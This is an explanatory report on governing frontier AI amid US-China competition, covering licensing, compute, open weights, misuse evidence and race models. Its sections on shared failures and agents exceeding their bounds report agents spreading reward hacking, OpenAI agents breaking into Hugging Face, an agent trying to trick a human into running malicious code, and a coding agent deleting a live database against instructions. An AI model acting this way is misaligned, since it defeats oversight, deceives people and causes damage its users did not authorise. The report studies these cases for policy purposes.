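# Limiting the harms of highly capable AI under great-power rivalry: licensing, monitoring, access controls and international agreements

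## What is being governed, and by whom

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules and international agreements that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which can work in almost any field that uses text, code or images. A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China build these models. The two governments compete to lead in the technology, and neither is bound by limits the other adopts.

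Suppose a company finishes a new model in March. By May, hospitals use it to read case notes and suggest diagnoses, banks use it to screen loans and payments, software firms use it to repair old code, and an army uses it to plan supply routes. Each customer has its own rules, but all of them run the same model, and its maker may not have had any of these uses in mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces part of the difficulty of managing risk to this generality. Most AI risk standards date from when systems were built for one task, and risk management normally begins by stating what the system is for.

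### Weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so the boundary moves with each release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference written mainly at Chinese institutions, defines the term by capability and sets no figure for model size or training compute. This works as a description but is awkward for a legislator, who needs a threshold of compute, capability or revenue above which a rule applies.

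The core of such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight. During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by going through billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when the network gets something wrong. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

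Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first phase of training, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The model needs compute again every time someone uses it, and models that reason step by step before answering need more. A government that got hold of a model's weights would therefore still need a large stock of chips to run the model for a whole health service or army.

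Customers rarely use a model directly. Developers build it into a system with a chat window, filters and connections to other software. A hospital's diagnostic assistant and an army's supply planner could look nothing alike but run on the same model. An agent is a system that can plan a task, use tools and carry out many steps with little human involvement.

### The technology and the industry in December 2026

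Frontier models can now complete software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and some are good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to alarm their makers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill in its safety framework. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October test of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Models are weaker on reliability, and Qiao and colleagues still judge agents not stable enough in complex real-world tasks.

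AI use has spread well beyond software. Qiao and colleagues cite EU statistics for 2025 in which more than 40% of firms in information and communication, and in professional, scientific and technical services, used AI. They also cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one business function. The EU figures are older but probably a safer guide to how many firms use AI, because the survey had only 1,719 respondents across 97 countries. A firm that already uses a model through its maker's interface can often switch to the next one with little work, so it is fair to assume a spread within weeks for the March model.

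The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three US "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. The American developers have much more compute. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers that are behind can make up part of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation depends on a stronger model, it helps developers catch up but cannot directly advance the frontier.

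Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. How far these trail the frontier depends on the yardstick:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.
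- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability over the first part of 2026. In October it found six to seven months in cyber capability.
- The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the significance of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between answers. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's flagship by then, and the six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capability dates from three months later. CAISI could estimate K3's cyber capability from only one benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave the estimate a wide margin of error. *Beijing’s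 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

Chinese models that outsiders can test seem to trail American ones by three to eight months. The lag behind American companies' in-house models is probably longer, although Chinese companies may hold models back too. The lag is a rough measure of how long a rule can keep a dangerous capability from the public.

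### What a developer can still take back

A developer can stop training while it is under way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused training. The companies bore the delay and paid for new safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring model activity adds roughly 20% to the compute bill for that activity. However, a model can already act during training. After an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume.

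Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that built it. Companies usually use their models internally first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Developers increasingly use internal models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). A company can switch off an internal model at once, but it cannot unlearn what the model has found out, and people outside may not know that the model exists. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined US and EU rules as of 2025 and identified three gaps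 through which internal systems could escape oversight, including ambiguity over whether the rules cover them.

Under restricted release, the maker gives access only to selected customers, and it can monitor their use and close their accounts. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, which gives a model to progressively larger groups, as a way to find faults before everyone has it. For example, software firms might get the March model in April, and hospitals in the autumn.

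Public release usually means hosted access, in which anyone may use the model through an app or a programming interface but the weights stay on servers that the maker controls. The maker can repair the model for every user at once or withdraw it altogether, though by then a hospital may have planned its night shift around it. Some effects also outlast the model, since withdrawing it does not restore data it has deleted. In July 2025, according to Qiao and colleagues, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes.

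A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, so that companies and governments could customize the model and run it on their own systems. A hosting site can take published weights down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has a copy keeps it. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can make them install a fix. But Bengio and colleagues note that open weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own devices, which a hospital would value, and let researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study and adapt a strong model.

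Theft can make a model's weights impossible to recall even if no one decided to release them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Where a rule can act

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists licensing, controls on the inputs to AI, pauses, and bilateral and multilateral agreements among existing proposals. Each applies at a different stage of a model's life cycle.

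| Point | Guardrail | How it works | The March model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls | National rules forbid or license the sale of goods or services, such as AI chips, to foreign buyers | A rival state struggles to train an equal, or to run one for a whole army |
| Training | Licensing | Above a threshold, a developer needs a government's permission to train | The company applies before it starts the run |
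| Release | Licensing, often with a safety case; access controls | A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Access controls limit who may use a model, hold its weights or obtain the chips to build one | Software firms get the model first, and hospitals wait for evidence on diagnoses |
| Use | Monitoring | Auditors check, users report incidents, and each sector has its own rules | A hospital reports a run of wrong diagnoses, and the banks hear of it |
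| Relations between states | International agreements, with verification and enforcement | States accept a common limit, check one another and answer breaches | Two rival armies accept the same limits |

The early points are easier to police. Chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, and a frontier training run fills a very large data center. But regulators who control chips cannot tell whether a chip will serve a hospital or an army. Regulators who control use can, but they have many more people to supervise, and a bank regulator sees only what the model does in banking. Military use often falls outside civilian schemes. Qiao and colleagues call it an important part of AI safety governance but leave it out of their study.

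Agreements between states also face a problem of trust. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Where verification is weak, a party can attempt a breakout, a secret advance while the others keep to the agreement. The response window is the time the others have to detect the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. If the leading countries are only months apart, that window may be short.

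In 2023 AI policy was mostly voluntary. Leading developers made commitments to the White House, and governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their strongest models, still largely by choice. California, New York and the EU have since turned some of these practices into formal requirements. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, these include risk reports on internal use. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request within hours. As of December 2026 Congress has passed none of the bills on frontier models before it. The US government restricts China's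 access to advanced chips, and the two governments have begun to talk about AI.

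## Why unconstrained deployment is thought unusually dangerous, and who disagrees

Electricity and the internet also spread into every industry, and governments mostly regulated them after something had gone wrong. People who want stricter treatment for AI need a reason why that approach would fail this time. Their argument has four premises:

1. One model serves many domains, so a flaw or a misuse can appear in all of them at once.
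2. Deployment outruns correction, so a model reaches its users before anyone has found and repaired its faults.
3. Some of the resulting harms are irreversible.
4. Those who deploy the model do not bear the full cost of the harm.

Together, these premises imply that developers and customers who decide for themselves will deploy sooner and with less protection than the public would choose, and that the public may learn of the mistake too late to undo it. No single premise is enough to support this conclusion. For example, a car maker may fit the same faulty brake to a million cars, but the accidents happen one at a time, so the maker can recall the rest. The argument supports some outside limit on deployment, but leaves open whether that should be a license, an audit or an export ban.

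The least disputed part of the argument is that the models are general-purpose. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) contrasts AI, a general-purpose technology in the hands of many private actors, with nuclear weapons, which began inside government.

The premise about cost describes what economists call an externality. If a thief uses the March model to rob a bank that never bought it, the bank and its customers bear the loss, while the model's maker keeps its fees. Courts can make the maker pay for some of the loss, but no company can pay more than it owns. Rivalry between states adds further pressure.

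The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one thought experiment, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from simple materials. If one person in ten million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and the police would have to stop every one. Bostrom concludes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states get much better at preventive policing and at cooperating with each other.

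"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) does not show that AI is a "black ball", meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. AI also differs from the paper's example of a homemade nuclear bomb because the same model can help defenders. The two sides of the debate over unconstrained deployment disagree about how much it would help them.

### A thousand systems and a thousand copies

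Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a diagnostic system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. They might use 1,000 different systems that fail independently, or they might all use copies of the same model, in which case a flaw in it would make every copy fail at once.

| In one year | 1,000 independent systems | 1,000 copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
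| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of no failures | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures | less than 1 in 10^60 | 1% |

With the copies, the chance that all 1,000 hospitals lose their system at once is nearly 10% over a decade. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing fails, so the copies look safer, and a regulator who judged by track record would probably prefer them.

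This matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures. When ten hospitals are in trouble, their neighbors can take the patients, but that is impossible when every hospital is in trouble. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100, the expected harm is about 110 units a year for the independent systems and 10,000 for the copies.

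In real deployments, failures are partly shared and partly independent, because hospitals add their own filters, data and human checks. But if only a tenth of the expected failures came from a common cause, the expected harm would still be about 1,090 units, ten times the figure for fully independent failures.

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because after a failure at one hospital the maker can repair every copy at once and protect the other 999. Shared flaws are therefore most dangerous where damage spreads faster than the maker can repair them, or where an attacker is looking for them and can use one flaw against all thousand hospitals.

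Agents can also pass failures to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by using a trick their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

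An evaluator who had tested these agents one at a time would have badly misjudged the team. But the setting was narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so whether cheating spreads depends on the model.

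### Misuse

Hacking offers some of the clearest evidence, because a test can establish whether an attack works. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying its cyber skills were dangerous, and skeptics suspected hype. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

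Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 well-known organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it by May. But Anthropic's program for defenders provided up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

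The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view of cyberattack skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, Tom Quinn reported for the trade site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

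Epoch AI concluded that if such skills became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That seems right, especially since an open-weight model was turning Firefox fixes into working attacks by October. Attackers already use AI. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cited real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

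Biology matters mainly for the premise about irreversibility, because nobody can recall a pathogen that spreads from person to person the way a company can restore a deleted database from a backup. The evidence that AI would help an attacker is thinner here. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, which is weaker evidence than tests showing that they would. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill, and that governments can tighten controls on the physical inputs without restricting AI.

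Large experiments on AI persuasion have produced differing results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model or a person. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

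The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they can fit into a conversation. When the researchers held a model to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered less than volume, and people were poor at noticing false claims. But among people the researchers reached again after a median of ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

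People in such experiments have agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' version argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

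The gap arises partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the voters given the covertly persuasive version never encountered the subject. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift on the study's attitude index would be about 0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the full group and 0.36 for the open conversation. Covert persuasion through an everyday assistant therefore looks like a weak route to harm. Open persuasion is much stronger, but people can see it happening and most of the effect wears off.

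### Agents that exceed their bounds

An agent can do harm without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products, and the company called their behavior unintended. It also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. This is fairly direct evidence that a company can be slow to correct its models' behavior, even when it is watching them before release.

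The AI Security Institute also found that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions in its tests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that one agent tried to trick a human into running malicious code. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. That number is hard to interpret because incidents under investigation are not confirmed harms, and the failure rate is unknown without the total number of agent runs.

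The graver fear is that people will lose the ability to correct AI agents. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become far more capable than people. The 2026 incidents do not show that agents are already beyond correction. Agents broke limits their makers had set, but OpenAI could still halt the work and restrict it.

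### Power and the slow loss of influence

AI could also concentrate power even when it works as its makers intend. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI might do this. The richest campaigns, companies and states get the best persuaders if access is unequal, and even if everyone has access, the developers still decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. It is similarly uncertain whether the March model would concentrate power when used in an army or a bank, because it strengthens whoever can afford to run it at scale, and nobody yet knows how many will be able to.

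Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some leverage even where they have no vote. If AI takes over their work one job at a time, each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but the leverage shrinks. A state that draws its revenue from data centers has less reason to listen to people it no longer needs to tax. Those people may then have too little influence left to reverse the change.

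This argument is about mechanisms, and no laboratory test could confirm it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial parallel, but they still need people to do the work of the civil service.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects on society will take decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies must build products around it and organizations must change how they work before it has much effect. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as one.

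They find that the delays are longest where errors do the most harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and medical regulators add further checks. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because each round of road testing had to be safe enough to allow the next. Although 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

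If this is right, the phrase "unconstrained deployment" is misleading for much of the economy. A hospital that adopts a model two months after its release already has licensed doctors, malpractice law and a safety committee. Deployment would outpace the correction of errors mainly where those errors do little harm.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply that the boldest adopters set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital having bought or approved a system. They also argue that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies, and that AI companies face few of the delays that hospitals do. Doctors' informal use does weaken the evidence from official hospital software, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides how to treat the patient. The point about AI companies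 is harder to answer because they use their own models so early.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. Attackers can use a new tool without waiting for institutional approval. On misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack and defense. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools ended up strengthening security. They admit that the early internet was less secure, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For AI, they propose strengthening society's defenses, an approach known as resilience, rather than restricting models.

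Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the core of this view but call AI transformative and expect capabilities to improve quickly. They still think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In one of their projects, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Such a result can go out of date within months, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

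### What restriction costs

Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Suppose the March model would save 100 hospital patients a month. If it is kept out of hospitals for six months, 600 patients die whom it would have saved. If the feared disaster would kill 100,000 people, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of an event that has never happened, so people who accept all the experimental results described here can still disagree about the rule.

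Restriction can also centralize power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous capabilities from the public would require increasingly intrusive measures, because rivals can match frontier models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium. A government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customer access to hosted ones, and take lasting authority over what companies may release. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled those rules back, and encryption later made online banking possible.

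They somewhat overstate the point about bottlenecks, because advanced chips are physical and come from few suppliers. But their worry about power is serious, and people who fear its concentration in AI companies ought to share it. A government that decides who may use the best models gains the same leverage those people don't want companies to have.

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case that AI misuse could be catastrophic. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a strict effort to keep capable models from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

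### What would tell the two views apart

Neither side disputes that one model serves many domains, but they could disagree about how often its failures coincide. Incident records could help settle this. If the same fault appeared in hospitals, banks and software firms in the same week, treating the deployments as 1,000 copies of one system would be close to accurate. It would be more accurate to treat them as independent systems if local filters and human checks usually caught the fault.

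The main dispute is over whether AI will be deployed faster than people can correct its problems. For ordinary uses, one can test this by measuring how long after a model's release organizations let it act on serious matters without human review. If hospitals and armies do so within months, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. If they take many years, most of the case for urgency no longer holds, except where it rests on misuse. For hacking, the test is how the number of successful attacks changes after a strong open-weight model appears. Both sides expect some rise, but Kapoor and Narayanan's view implies that it should subside as defenders use the same tools.

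The main question about irreversible harm is whether AI would help novices make biological weapons. Researchers could test this by having novices, some with AI help and some without, do harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills. If the AI group did much better, that would undercut the claim that the need for hands-on skill is a reliable barrier. The persuasion results are already evidence against treating every strong effect as permanent.

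Kapoor and Narayanan raise little objection to the premise about cost, but they object that restrictions burden the companies that build tools instead of the people who misuse them. OpenAI's two-week pause in training is evidence that developers show some restraint when caution is expensive, but a six-month pause while a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence.

Self-improving AI would change this dispute most. The evidence for it would be an agent that repeatedly does open-ended AI research without human direction and produces work that expert reviewers accept. Progress in AI would then depend much less on how fast people can do research, although hospitals would still need committees to approve its use.

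## How competition between states weakens restraint

A government could deploy a model it considers too risky because it expects its rival to deploy one anyway. Suppose the American and Chinese armies each have a new model for planning operations, and each thinks its model needs six more months of testing. Each would rather both armies test than both deploy now. But each would do best if it deployed while the other tested, and worst if it tested while the other deployed. Each cell in the table gives the outcome's value to the United States, then its value to China.

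| | China tests | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| The US tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The US deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China tests, the US gets a payoff of 4 by deploying and 3 by testing. If China deploys, the US gets 2 by deploying and 1 by testing. The US therefore does better by deploying whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both deploy and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither state is reckless or misinformed.

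*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares this game with the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. The games differ because a hunter prefers stag to rabbit. If deploying alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because an untested model might misdirect the army that uses it, each state prefers to test as long as the other does. But testing alone is still worth only 1, so with these numbers the US should test only if it thinks the chance that China will also test is above two in three.

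Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the main obstacle to cooperation between states. If the US could keep testing while China deployed without suffering much harm, so that testing alone was worth 1.5, it would test if the chance of China also testing was above 50%. If testing alone was worth more than 2, the US would test whatever China did. The American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb was largely about the payoff from holding back alone. Opponents of the program thought the US could safely fall behind for a while, while advocates thought falling behind would be catastrophic.

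Repetition also encourages restraint, because a state that exploits its rival today can expect the rival to respond in the next round. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so the two countries have many rounds, unless one round turns out to be decisive.

States can also threaten each other without meaning to. Jervis calls this the security dilemma: much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast. A model that finds flaws in a government's own software can also find them in a rival's. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built one, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

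### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each competitor choose how much safety to give up. They wrote about development teams, but the model works equally well for states:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
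3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

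Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 0.9, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The laggard can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the laggard cuts, and the leader has to cut too.

This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, but it already gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

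In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would bring that risk back down to 40%. A closer laggard therefore makes the leader more dangerous, even though the laggard never builds anything.

It is no surprise that hostility raises the risk. The odd result concerns information. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams:

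| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know even its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race, so it takes fewer risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team's capability is public, any two closely matched teams will cut corners, however capable they are. But in the last row of the table, where capability matters less and risk-taking more, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. More competitors usually make matters worse. With five fully hostile teams and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

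### Luck, and how much a lead is worth

The higher score always wins in that model, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. Its decisiveness parameter determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at 6.

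In one model of races between states, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's positions in the race. In the model's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge reduces the danger, since states that learn they are far apart in the race compete less.

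The risk also grows if the loser's precautions matter, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case seems closer to AI, where both countries run their models whoever is ahead. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and both sides contribute equally to overall safety, the formula lowers each state's safety level by up to 45%.

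Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the US spent far more and became secretive. It went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the US also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain much of the change.

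The missile example is weaker because the US held a false belief about its rival, whereas the states in the model are uncertain but not mistaken. In the late 1950s, the US built missiles quickly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four.

The models also differ on whether a bigger lead makes the world safer. In the work of Armstrong and colleagues, it does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from deploying a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of related work by Stafford, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Export controls, which aim to widen the American lead, might therefore make a confident leader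 more careful but lead a very hostile laggard to take more risks.

### One race or several

Writers in Lawfare, a site on national security law, object that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. They add that knowledge leaks, so a leader's progress also helps its rivals. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, which means training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. None of these race models allows for one side's progress speeding up the other's.

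American officials' idea of winning has also changed. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many in the Biden administration feared that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would gain lasting dominance. President Trump's advisers are divided on whether AGI is near. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

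China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on adoption and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths toward it. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to centralize compute, which a state project to build AGI would need. This is stronger evidence against such a project than the wording of the plans, because a government preparing a sudden push for AGI would be unlikely to announce it. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, so at least some Chinese companies are competing on capability.

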